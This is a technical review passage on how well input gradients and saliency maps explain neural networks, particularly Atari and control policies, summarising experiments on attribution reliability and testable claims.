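∂M/∂g = (∂M/∂I)·(∂I/∂g)

One choice of M in *Sensitivity as an Arbitrary Output Variable for Differentiable Rendering* (2026) is a classifier's logit for "folding chair" in a picture of a dining room. The map scores each material in the room instead of each pixel, and it highlights a chrome wall that reflects the scene. The sign is worth keeping, as it is with pixels. The paper colours a scene property blue if raising it lowers the output and red if raising it increases the output.

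Beresna and Fiume tested their derivatives by changing the top-ranked properties slightly, one at a time, and rendering the scene again. For a glare index, the measured effects came in the predicted order. For average brightness, the top property was right, but the lower ranks differed from the prediction because effects below 0.0001 disappeared in the renderer's random noise. They did not run this test on the classifier's logit.

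Old video games are harder because they draw objects at whole-pixel positions, so a pixel's derivative with respect to an object's position is either zero or undefined. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes a software version of the Atari console that reproduces the screens of 64 games exactly. Where the console's logic has no useful derivative, the backward pass uses the slope of a smoothed version, such as a sigmoid in place of a yes-or-no branch. These surrogate gradients depend on how steep the sigmoid is, and if it is too steep, almost no gradient passes back.

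With a simulator, an engineer can also move the ball by one pixel, redraw the frame and run the policy again. This is often the better choice for a sharp-edged ball, because the move turns some pixels from black to white. That is far more than the change of about 0.005 that reached the edge of a linear region in a typical digit classifier.

### Directions that no scene produces

Only the part of a gradient along directions in which the inputs can change enters the chain rule, so the rest can take almost any value without affecting the sensitivity. In the joint example, adding λ(s² + c² − 1) to the output changes nothing at any real angle, because s² + c² = 1 there, but it adds 2λ(s, c) to the gradient. With λ = −2.51, the gradient at θ = 0.1 changes from (8, 5) to (7.5, 0), while the sensitivity to the angle is still 7.46.

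*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) builds a similar pair of functions for two successive values, where the second is always δ times the first:

f₁ = βx₂

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The functions f₁ and f₃ agree on every pair of values that can occur, but the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0 for f₁ and −γδ for f₃. In the paper's tests, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and two forms of Integrated Gradients all gave x₁ a score of zero for f₁ and a non-zero score for f₃.

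The paper counts this as a failure because it requires models that agree on all possible data to get the same attributions. That is reasonable for explaining normal operation. But if a sensor fault breaks the link between the two values, f₁ and f₃ behave differently, and the gradient correctly reflects that. The paper also requires an input to get zero if it makes no difference once the other inputs are known. Here both x₁ and x₂ would get zero, because each determines the other. It makes more sense to explain the output by whatever state variable underlies both inputs. If x₁ rises slightly and x₂ follows, either function changes by βδ per unit of x₁.

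In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a real network's gradient lies in unrealistic directions. They trained a generative model on handwritten digits and used it to make 32 × 32 images. Each image has 1,024 pixels, but it can change in only ten independent directions and remain a possible output of the generator. They then trained a classifier on these images to more than 99% accuracy and projected its gradients onto those ten directions.

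On average, the projection had 0.31 of the gradient's length, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. The squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up, so roughly nine-tenths of the gradient's squared length lay in directions that the generator could not produce. This part looked like unrelated spots. People comparing the two parts chose the realistic one as more structured in 580 of 600 trials and never chose the other. Training the network to resist adversarial changes raised the projection's share of the gradient's length from 0.31 to 0.68.

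Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier with no test errors can still have completely unrealistic gradients on almost half its inputs. Even a direction chosen at random from the realistic ones looks structured, so a gradient's structured appearance does not guarantee that it has anything to do with the network. All these measurements are for classifiers, and the share could be quite different for a game-playing policy.

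Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, give a reason why such gradients survive training. As with an input whose normalised value is always zero, training never adjusts the first-layer weights on a pixel that is black (zero) in every training image, so its derivative depends on their random starting values. The same is true of any combination of pixels that is always zero. For a network with m hidden units, of which k are active, and d input directions, of which ℓ never occur in the data, they prove that the gradient's length in the unused directions is very likely at least

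√(kℓ / (2md))

If half the units are active and nine-tenths of the directions are unused, this is 0.47, regardless of how long training lasts. The theorem assumes a single hidden layer and data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the effect.

### Small changes that mislead a policy

Adversarial perturbations combine small effects from many inputs. Suppose an Atari policy has 28,224 inputs, and the derivative of one output with respect to each input has size 0.05. Changing every input by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output adds 28,224 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 1.41 to it. If the changes had random signs instead, most would cancel and the typical effect would be 0.0084, which is 168 times smaller. Ordinary camera noise resembles these random changes, so a policy can work well in normal use and still be vulnerable to adversarial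 perturbations.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, found that policies for four Atari games often lost half their score or more after input changes too small to show up in an ordinary 8-bit image. Sensitivity to unnatural directions is therefore a real property of the policy. A security engineer needs to know about it, but it can mislead someone who wants to know why the agent moved left in an ordinary game. The gradient can also lead to meaningful patterns. When the attack on a Pong agent had to concentrate on a few pixels, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

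Realistic observations can also make a policy fail. In simulated robot games, *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained opponents that won by moving in ways that made the other player's policy act badly, without altering its inputs directly. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven robot policies, which take images and instructions as input, under disturbances such as blocked views, delayed actions and extra objects. The policies kept only 50% to 65% of their normal success rate. Those changes are large, so even a gradient restricted to realistic directions may not predict their effects.

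### Blurring instead of differentiating

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, argue that gradient maps of agents are hard to interpret because a gradient can pick out changes without physical meaning. Following it tends to lead away from realistic images. They replace the derivative with a blur around one point (i, j) of the newest frame I_t:

Φ(I_t, i, j) = I_t ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I_t, σ_A) ⊙ M(i, j)

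A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, with σ_A = 3 setting the width of the blur. M is a mask between 0 and 1, a bell-shaped spot with a variance of 25 centred on (i, j), and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result is blurred near the point and unchanged far away. The point's score is

S(i, j) = ½·‖z(original) − z(blurred)‖²

where z is the list of all the action logits. Computing this at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 extra runs for an 80 × 80 frame. Greydanus and colleagues read the score as a squared directional derivative, approximated by a finite step towards the blurred frame. They hypothesise that restricting the change to a visually meaningful direction is what makes the maps easier to read.

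Greydanus and colleagues tested the blur method by adding "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that showed an expert's preferred action. Some agents trained with these hints and others with random ones. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the blur maps made the difference clear in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. This is good evidence that the method can find a strong dependence on a known part of the screen, but it doesn't show that plain gradients would have missed it.

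The score also has weaknesses. Squaring removes the sign, and using raw logits brings back the problem of shared shifts. If blurring a region raised all six of Pong's logits by 1, the region would score 3 even though no action probability had changed. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

Blurred frames can be unnatural too. A single white pixel on a black background keeps only a few percent of its brightness after this blur, so a tiny ball nearly disappears, which never happens during a Pong rally. Sarpong and Commey point out that blurred, zeroed or replaced inputs typically lie far from the training data, where the network is extrapolating. They recommend filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model, though somebody then has to validate that second model. Blurring also leaves evenly coloured areas unchanged, so they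 score zero however strongly the policy would respond to something appearing there, which partly explains the clean background in a blur map.

The blur method is still in use. Beylier and colleagues adapted it to an internal layer of their agents. Others have proposed different ways to alter the image. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five such methods on four games and concluded that the best choice depends on the situation. Saulières cites a call for more research on which perturbation suits which task.

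### A comparison on Breakout and Seaquest

Rosynski and colleagues reply that meaningless directions are "not always" an issue. They trained four kinds of agent, two based on action values and two on policy gradients, with and without memory. The games were Breakout and Seaquest, although not every agent played both. They then compared the plain gradient with five other methods, including two variants of Grad-CAM that they developed themselves:

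| Method | Their findings |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Noise mixed with important features in all agents and both games |
| Guided backpropagation | Most features, and the steadiest from frame to frame, but weak on the paddle in Breakout |
| Grad-CAM | Better on the paddle, but often inverted, and blind to Seaquest's oxygen bar and rescued divers |
| Guided Grad-CAM, and their variant of it | Very unstable, with nothing that the other methods had not shown |
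| Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation's rule | Very clear for one Breakout agent and a barely trained Seaquest agent, but nothing for the well-trained one |

They judge the plain gradient "only very poorly suited" to debugging, so the case for gradients rests mainly on guided backpropagation, which also exposed the wiring errors in their Seaquest agent. But guided backpropagation does not compute the derivative that Greydanus and colleagues criticise, so a readable map from it can't show that the plain gradient points in a meaningful direction.

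The plain maps contained some useful information. In Breakout they highlighted the part of the wall where a breakthrough would earn many points, and in Seaquest they also showed the value stream's stronger response to the oxygen bar. Rosynski and colleagues judged this by looking at the maps, but a bright area can be easy to recognise even if changing it would not alter the action. They found no sign that Grad-CAM or their first variant of it highlighted the features that decided the agent's move.

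## Experiments on how well gradients predict a network's behaviour

A researcher can test whether a gradient predicts a network's behaviour by choosing a specific question, such as whether the output rises when one input rises, and comparing the gradient's prediction with the network's output on changed inputs. Rosynski and colleagues instead judged maps by eye, which cannot show whether the prediction is right. Most tests that make this comparison use classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, or regressors, which predict a quantity, so their results apply to policies only as far as policies resemble those networks.

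### What a gradient can tell apart

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Someone who sees only the attribution must choose between two hypotheses about a network near one observation, for example that the output does not respond to a certain input, or that it does. Specificity is the probability that they accept the first hypothesis when it is true. The detection rate is the probability that they reject it when it is false. (The paper calls this rate "sensitivity", but it is not a slope.) Each figure is taken for the network on which the decision rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a detection rate of 1. The two figures add up to at most 1 for any rule that ignores the attribution, so a useful rule needs a higher sum.

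Let δ be the largest change to the input and ε a slope. The output is insensitive to the input if no change up to δ moves it by more than δε/2, and sensitive if some such change moves it by more than δε. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if δ is small enough, a rule based on the gradient can correctly identify every sensitive and every insensitive case.

This follows from the first-order formula, whose error is at most ε/4 per unit of change when δ is small enough. The size of the derivative is then at most ε/2 + ε/4 = 3ε/4 for an insensitive input and greater than ε − ε/4 = 3ε/4 for a sensitive one, so comparing it with 3ε/4 always classifies the input correctly.

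The proof's weak point is that δ must be "small enough" for the particular function. No single δ works for every differentiable function, because a function can be flat at the observation and climb steeply just beyond it. For the pole policy's score at a lean of 0.19 radians, δ = 0.01 works because the score is exactly linear up to 0.2.

### Why complete methods can fail at this task

The other main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley method. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for these methods specificity and the detection rate never add up to more than 1, however small the changes are, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than a guess.

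A policy with the lean as its only input is enough to show why. Compare two possible scores:

z₁ = 8·|θ − 0.05|

z₂ = 0.4

Both scores are 0.4 at θ = 0.1 and at a baseline of θ = 0, so a complete method must attribute a difference of zero to the lean in both cases. But near θ = 0.1 the first score rises by 8 per radian while the second never changes, so the gradients, 8 and 0, distinguish the two policies.

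The general proof likewise keeps the function unchanged in a neighbourhood of the observation and changes it further away until its average over the baseline gives any chosen attribution. This requires a baseline that extends outside that neighbourhood and a class of networks flexible enough to contain the changed functions, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size.

The worst case in a theorem may not occur in trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse an average case using simple functions, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

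### Tests on tables and images

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, most with about ten numbers per case, on subjects such as the origin of wines and credit approval. The other three were sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks for one table predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, and all the others were classifiers.

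The researchers took 20 test cases per network and changed one input at a time, using 20 evenly spaced values up to 10% of the input's range in either direction. For images, they did this with ten sampled pixels. They ran the network on the changed cases to see whether raising the input gave a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions alone, using sign and size for the first and only size for the second.

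Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for noisy copies of the input) often beat guessing, sometimes by a wide margin. But they failed in some cases, and nothing known in advance showed which cases those would be. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

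The pole policy shows why a gradient can predict a simple function's behaviour well. Suppose the lean ranges from −0.3 to 0.3 radians, so the test changes it by up to 0.06. The sign of the score's gradient then gives the right answer to the first question at every lean except those between 0.200 and 0.211. In that band the slope is already −4, but the lower half of the test range contains most of the rise towards the peak, so its average is still lower. The function has only one bend, so there are few places where the sign can be wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the gradient to hold over the tested range.

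The image result is consistent with the proof about small changes. After scaling, 10% of a pixel's range is 0.1, nearly 20 times the change that typically reached the edge of a linear region in Lee and colleagues' digit classifier. Results were similar for changes from 1% to 50% of the range, but even 1% is about twice that distance. With smaller changes, the computer's rounding began to hide the effect, and sometimes the output did not change at all. The changes for which the gradient is certain to be right may therefore be too small to matter to anyone who wants to know about a visible change.

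### Querying the network repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend settling on an exact question and then running the network enough times to answer it. To find out whether an input matters within a range of width δ, pick n random values in that range and run the network on each. If the output never moves, call it insensitive. An output that really is insensitive always passes. If the output moves by at least ε somewhere and its slope never exceeds L, their formula for the probability of catching this is

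1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. The paper's example is a watermark covering ten pixels, with the same L, ε and δ. Detecting its influence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, takes roughly 20,000 runs. The formula gives a similar number if each further pixel multiplies the chance of a hit by 0.4. The chance for ten pixels is then 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, and a 90% detection rate takes about 22,000 runs.

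Running a small policy 20,000 times is practical because a computer can process the runs in large batches. For an Atari policy with 28,224 inputs, testing each input separately at 20 values takes 564,480 runs for a single frame, and testing all combinations is impossible. Computing the gradient takes much less compute. Using it to choose which inputs to test saves time but can miss inputs in a saturated policy, such as the rotation of the falling pole.

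The stated probability also depends on L, the steepest slope anywhere in the range. L is rarely known for a deep network, but each run still gives the actual output for the change tested.

### Do large gradients mark the inputs a classifier needs?

People who read saliency maps often assume that inputs with large gradients matter more to the prediction than inputs with small ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this on image classifiers in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked each image's pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit and made two new datasets. One kept only the top-ranked pixels, say 10%, the other kept the same number of bottom-ranked pixels, and both set all other pixels to zero. They trained a new network on each dataset and subtracted the second network's test accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means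 the pixels with large gradients are more useful for the task.

For small fully connected networks, the score was positive on photographs of house numbers but close to zero on pictures of clothing. For larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever the datasets kept less than about 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were better for recognising the image than those with the largest.

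The scores became positive on all four datasets after adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. They grew with the size of the changes used in training. When the datasets kept 20% of the pixels, for example, one CIFAR-10 network scored about −5 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

A shift shared by all logits can change the gradient of a single logit but not the gradient of the training loss, and Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with both gradients. They also tried a signed ranking, which multiplies each gradient by the sign of the pixel's value. For ordinarily trained networks, this ranking was no better than a random one on clothing images, but on CIFAR-10 it did better than ranking by absolute values when the datasets kept less than half the pixels. Adversarially trained networks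 still did better with the signed ranking than ordinarily trained ones.

Retraining makes these scores hard to interpret. They measure how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The outline of the blanked area could also reveal the object, which might raise the score for pixels with small gradients. Without retraining, however, the blanked images would be unlike any the networks were trained on, and Shah and colleagues found that the results then varied between kinds of network.

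### A digit in one half of the image

To avoid this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues made images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image had a top and a bottom half. One half, chosen at random, contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other contained a square pattern that was the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet ordinarily trained networks had large gradients in both halves, while adversarially trained networks had large gradients only on the digit.

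When the digit was always in the top half, the ordinary networks' gradients were also large only on the digit. Shah and colleagues call it "feature leakage" when the gradient for one image also marks places where evidence appears in other images.

A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose an input has ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is +1 or −1 and gives the class. The sign of the sum of the first five numbers classifies every case correctly, and the sum's gradient is 1 for each of the five, whichever one is nonzero. A network with a hidden layer could have a large gradient only at the nonzero number, but Shah and colleagues prove that for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, a solution with the widest margin between the classes has equally large gradients at all five positions. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way,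 but with adversarial training the gradient was large only at the nonzero number.

The gradient is correct here, because drawing part of a digit over the square pattern would change the output, and the derivative measures the start of that change. But it would be wrong to conclude that the pattern contributed to the present prediction. The same could easily happen in a shooting game where enemies appear in many places. A bright patch on empty background may mean that an enemy there would matter. Switching to another attribution method may not help, since Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and a method that covers up parts of the image all showed leakage too.

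The leftover starting weights that Melamed and colleagues studied probably don't explain the poor scores on real images. Shah and colleagues found that, on the four real datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them.

### Checking that a map depends on the weights

A saliency map that stays the same when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones cannot explain what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this to test maps for image classifiers. They replaced more and more of the weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared each new map with the original.

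Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. Maps from gradient × input and Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because multiplying by the input keeps the picture visible whatever the gradient is. Their signed scores, however, became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

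Another check used a network trained to memorise shuffled training labels. The plain gradient maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Failing this test is a serious fault. It also makes it seem surprising that Rosynski and colleagues found wiring errors with guided backpropagation. However, the test changes only the network's weights, while a wrongly connected layer also changes its structure.

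Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the check the bare minimum for an explanation method. A program that painted some of the network's weights onto the image as colours would pass, because the colours would change with the weights, but it would explain nothing. A map of absolute gradients can also pass, even though it leaves out the signs.

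Maps may change for a reason unrelated to what the network learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights can make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients, and notes that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. Plain gradients of a differentiable output were very likely to pass the check anyway, because the chain rule guarantees that they are computed from the weights.

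### The Lorenz equations

A trained network's reasons are usually unknown, which makes it hard to say whether an explanation is right. Several studies from 2026 get around this by starting with a system whose workings they know completely. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, use the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model from weather research with three variables:

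dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

They trained a ReLU regressor with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. Its forecasts were accurate, with a typical error of 0.67%. They also used the equations to compute exactly how the true future state changes with the present one, and compared this with the network's gradients at 500 points.

They built matching references for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients by putting the true derivatives into those formulas. Methods generally agreed well with the reference of their own kind. Apart from one variant of relevance propagation, the correlation between the sizes was 0.86 to 0.99, but it fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 against a reference of another kind. Agreement on signs fell less, from 90% to 100% in matched comparisons to 65% to 76% in mismatched ones. This supports the algebraic result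 that gradients and contributions are different quantities, even in a system with only three inputs.

The system's path has two wing-shaped lobes with an unstable region between them. Surprisingly, the network's gradients matched the true derivatives better in the unstable region, where its forecasts were worst, than in the stable lobes, where they were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors don't grow much in the lobes, so a network can have the wrong gradients there and still forecast well.

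This tests the network rather than the gradient. Backpropagation computed the network's slopes correctly throughout, but those slopes did not always match the real system's. A policy that balances a pole well may likewise have gradients that differ from the gains an engineer would derive from the physics, especially in states where errors correct themselves.

The evidence for larger regressors is mixed. Higgs and colleagues describe two studies of weather-forecasting networks. In the first, by Tian and colleagues, GraphCast's derivatives were numerically exact, but compared with a conventional weather model, the network was about ten times too sensitive to moisture and lacked the expected response to upstream conditions. In the second, by Baño-Medina and colleagues, a different network and a physical model gave very similar sensitivities for a cyclone.

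### Molecules with several identical motifs

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 classifiers by setting the network weights by hand. Each classifier detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms, in a molecule. The classifiers made no errors on millions of real molecules, and since the researchers knew which atoms each one uses, they could score explanations against the truth. The score is the probability that a random atom from the motif ranks above a random atom outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

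Each classifier had two alternative final steps. One, called max-pooling, takes the maximum of the motif signals over all atoms. With max-pooling, the plain gradient scored 0.972 on average. But the derivative of max(a, b) is 1 for the larger number and 0 for the smaller, so when a molecule contained several copies of the motif, the gradient reached only one of them. The lowest score, 0.870, was for a very common motif, a carbon atom with one hydrogen and three other neighbours.

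The other final step saturates. Its output is 1 − max(0, 1 − p), where p is the signal at a single atom. This is the flat-topped function from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Once a motif is present, p is at least 1 and backpropagation returns zero. The plain gradient's score fell to exactly 0.500, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.999.

Both versions detect the same motifs in the same molecules, so a design detail that doesn't affect the decisions can determine whether an explanation is almost perfect or useless. In a policy with max-pooling, two equally threatening enemies could get very different gradients. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their results to rank methods in general, because hand-set networks can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in trained networks.

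### The differentiable Atari console

The software console that Maier and colleagues built is closer to game-playing agents, but we have learned little about them from it so far. They differentiated the picture in Space Invaders with respect to the joystick. Although the joystick moves the player's cannon, the ordinary gradient was zero everywhere because positions are in whole pixels. When they used a surrogate gradient for the cannon's position, the gradient was nonzero only at the cannon's edges. The reverse calculation also correctly showed that pushing the joystick right would move the cannon right, and that pushing it up or down would have no effect.

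This shows that the console can produce gradients that researchers can check against a known mechanism. The study is qualitative, covers one scene, and does not score attribution methods. Maier and colleagues note that it explains the console itself and includes no learned agent. A fair test of policy explanations would also need an agent whose reasons are known.

### Policies with a few sensors

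The experiments on tables and the Lorenz system are the best evidence about policies that read a handful of sensors. The networks are similar in size and type, and a regressor's continuous output is much like a motor command. Leakage is also less of a concern because each sensor always measures the same thing. Evidence about the lean never appears in the input for the angular velocity, much as in the images where the digit was always at the top. It is therefore reasonable to expect gradients to predict the effects of moderate changes fairly often in such policies.

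The results on tabular data may not carry over to control policies. Many control policies saturate, and the experiments did not examine saturated networks separately. The experiments also changed one input at a time, but some inputs, such as the sine and cosine of a joint angle, can only change together.

These are also the policies for which nobody has to rely on the gradient, because trying 20 values for each of ten sensors takes only 200 runs. The gradient remains useful for designing controllers and analysing their stability, but changing the input and running the policy is an easier way to find out how a change of a given size affects the action.

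### Policies that receive images

The classifier results are mainly a reason to doubt input gradients for policies with pixel inputs. Both kinds of network process images with convolutional layers, and objects in games move around, the condition that produced leakage. Policies tend to be shallower than the large classifiers that Shah and colleagues used, and game graphics are simpler than photographs, so policy gradients with respect to the input could be more reliable. But gradients also performed only about as well as guessing for the standard convolutional networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained on small, simple images of digits.

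The two tests also differ from what people usually want to know about an agent. One covers single pixels, while a moving ball changes many pixels at once. Adding up the derivatives of those pixels might cancel some of the noise, but each pixel changes by much more than 10% of its range, so the sum could be more or less accurate than the individual derivatives. The other test measures which pixels help a new network predict the correct label, but a game frame usually has no single correct action to use as a label. Neither result shows how often gradient maps of agents are misleading. Measuring that requires changing objects in the game and running the policy again, which takes one run per change instead of thousands of runs for individual pixels.

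## From one gradient to claims about the learned policy

A bright patch over the ball in Pong means that the score for "up" responds to these pixels. It may also lead people to claim that the agent responds to the ball, that it has learned to track the ball, or that it does so in order to return it, but none of these claims follows from the gradient.

### The ladder of claims

If an output is differentiable at the present observation and its derivative with respect to an input is not zero, the output depends on that input near that observation. By the first-order formula, a small enough change to the input must change the output. If the output never depended on the input, the derivative would be zero everywhere, so one nonzero derivative disproves the claim that the network ignores the input.

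A derivative of zero proves much less: when the software clips an input, for example, it can hide a large contribution.

Stronger claims need evidence that the gradient doesn't contain:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| This output responds to small changes in this input, at this observation | A nonzero derivative |
| The output responds to a change of a certain size | Running the network on the changed input |
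| The policy responds to an object, such as the ball | Moving the object and letting the game draw the new frame |
| It responds in the same way elsewhere | Repeating the test in other situations |
| It represents the object, or follows a strategy | Tests on which rival explanations predict different behaviour |
| Agents trained this way do the same | Training more agents |

Claims about representations and strategies are the hardest to test because very different mechanisms can have similar gradients. In a game that always unfolds the same way, an agent could use the ball's position as a clock and press "up" whenever the ball reaches a certain spot. The gradient could be large over the ball both for that agent and for one that predicts where the ball will land. Putting the ball where it never goes in ordinary play would reveal the difference.

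### Claims that researchers have based on maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers use saliency maps of agents. They started with 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of map. Eleven of these papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and they made 46 claims between them:

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further test |
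|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ("Jacobian") | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring part of the image | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Masking a whole object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention weights inside the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |

All 46 claims treat bright areas as the agent's focus. None of the 21 claims based on gradient maps came with a further experiment. These 21 come from four papers, mostly from one published in 2018, so they reflect the habits of a few research groups. One of them is Wang and colleagues' explanation for their Enduro maps.

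Some of the claims are unfalsifiable. One is that a diver in Seaquest is "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at", and it is unclear what observation would show that the agent had not misunderstood the diver. Other claims were easy to test. One group suspected from its object maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so it placed an extra pellet beside the agent's usual path. The agent left the pellet and repeated its moves from training.

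### A template for claims that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in one form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

In the best-known story about Breakout, X is the bricks, R is recognising a partly finished tunnel through the wall, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel. An experimenter can move the bricks and measure where the ball goes. They can't observe R directly, but they can check its consequences for X and B.

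The change made to the input has to suit the claim being tested. Blurring pixels, which Atrey and colleagues call a distortion, changes the picture but not the game's state. Mirroring the whole screen changes the state but preserves the concept, because the ball, paddle and tunnel keep the same relation to each other. Teleporting the player changes both the state and the concept, so the result is hard to interpret.

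"Exploratory Not Explanatory" uses ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object, to study agents trained on Breakout and Amidar. It argues that a trained network's representations are fixed, so if a Breakout agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should be salient wherever it is.

That premise is questionable, because an agent could recognise every tunnel and still find one on the left less useful than one on the right. A changed map is therefore strong evidence that the agent doesn't aim at tunnels in general, but only weak evidence that it doesn't recognise them.

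### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In the original frame, the tunnel was highly salient. Its saliency weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. When they mirrored the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, the pattern also did not move to the new tunnel. The high saliency in the original frame evidently depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence.

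The mirrored examples are blur maps, and the paper reports no gradient results for Breakout. It compares maps with other maps and does not measure whether the agent aimed at the moved tunnel, so B remains untested.

### Changing the score in Amidar

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player has to cover a board of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, possibly because the agent uses it to track its progress. The game is deterministic, and the same score tends to go with the same position.

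Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 runs. The agent collected less reward under these changes, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency:

| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
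|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Gradient maps did slightly better than the others, but their correlation of 0.286 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Some of that correlation may be an artefact of how the researchers handled early deaths. After an early death, they held the reward at its last value and set the saliency to zero, so deaths alone would tend to change both.

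The experiment supports the weakest reading of the maps. Changing the score did change what the agent achieved, so the agent does depend on those pixels. What the maps could not show was how: nearly the same saliency went with very different results. (A falling score that starts at 3,000 never occurs in real play, so some of the damage may simply come from unfamiliar input.)

### Moving the enemies in Amidar

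The researchers watched the maps and thought enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This would suggest that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. To check whether saliency rose with proximity, the researchers recorded the distance and saliency of each of five enemies over 1,000 frames.

For gradient maps, the correlations ranged from −0.055 to −0.145. The negative sign means that closer enemies were slightly more salient, but distance accounted for at most 2% of the variation. So the impression was mostly wrong, and the researchers could have learned this from recorded play alone.

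Atrey and colleagues also moved salient enemies closer and further away. For gradient maps, the appendix lists a slope, correlation and p-value of 0 for all five enemies. They take this to mean that distance has no effect on the gradient, but a true correlation of zero would have a p-value of 1. The entries look more like a failed calculation, perhaps because the measured saliency never varied, so they are poor evidence for or against an effect. For object maps, where the figures are plausible, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039.

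Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring, not explaining. They tested only two games and one training algorithm, so they can't show how often maps mislead, but their tests show that natural readings of a map can be wrong. Beylier and colleagues observe that researchers have used maps of agents mainly to explore. Validation has been slow to improve. Maier and colleagues point out that one group checked its maps against human eye movements, which are a fact about people and not about the agent's computation.

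### Blurring the camera images of a robot

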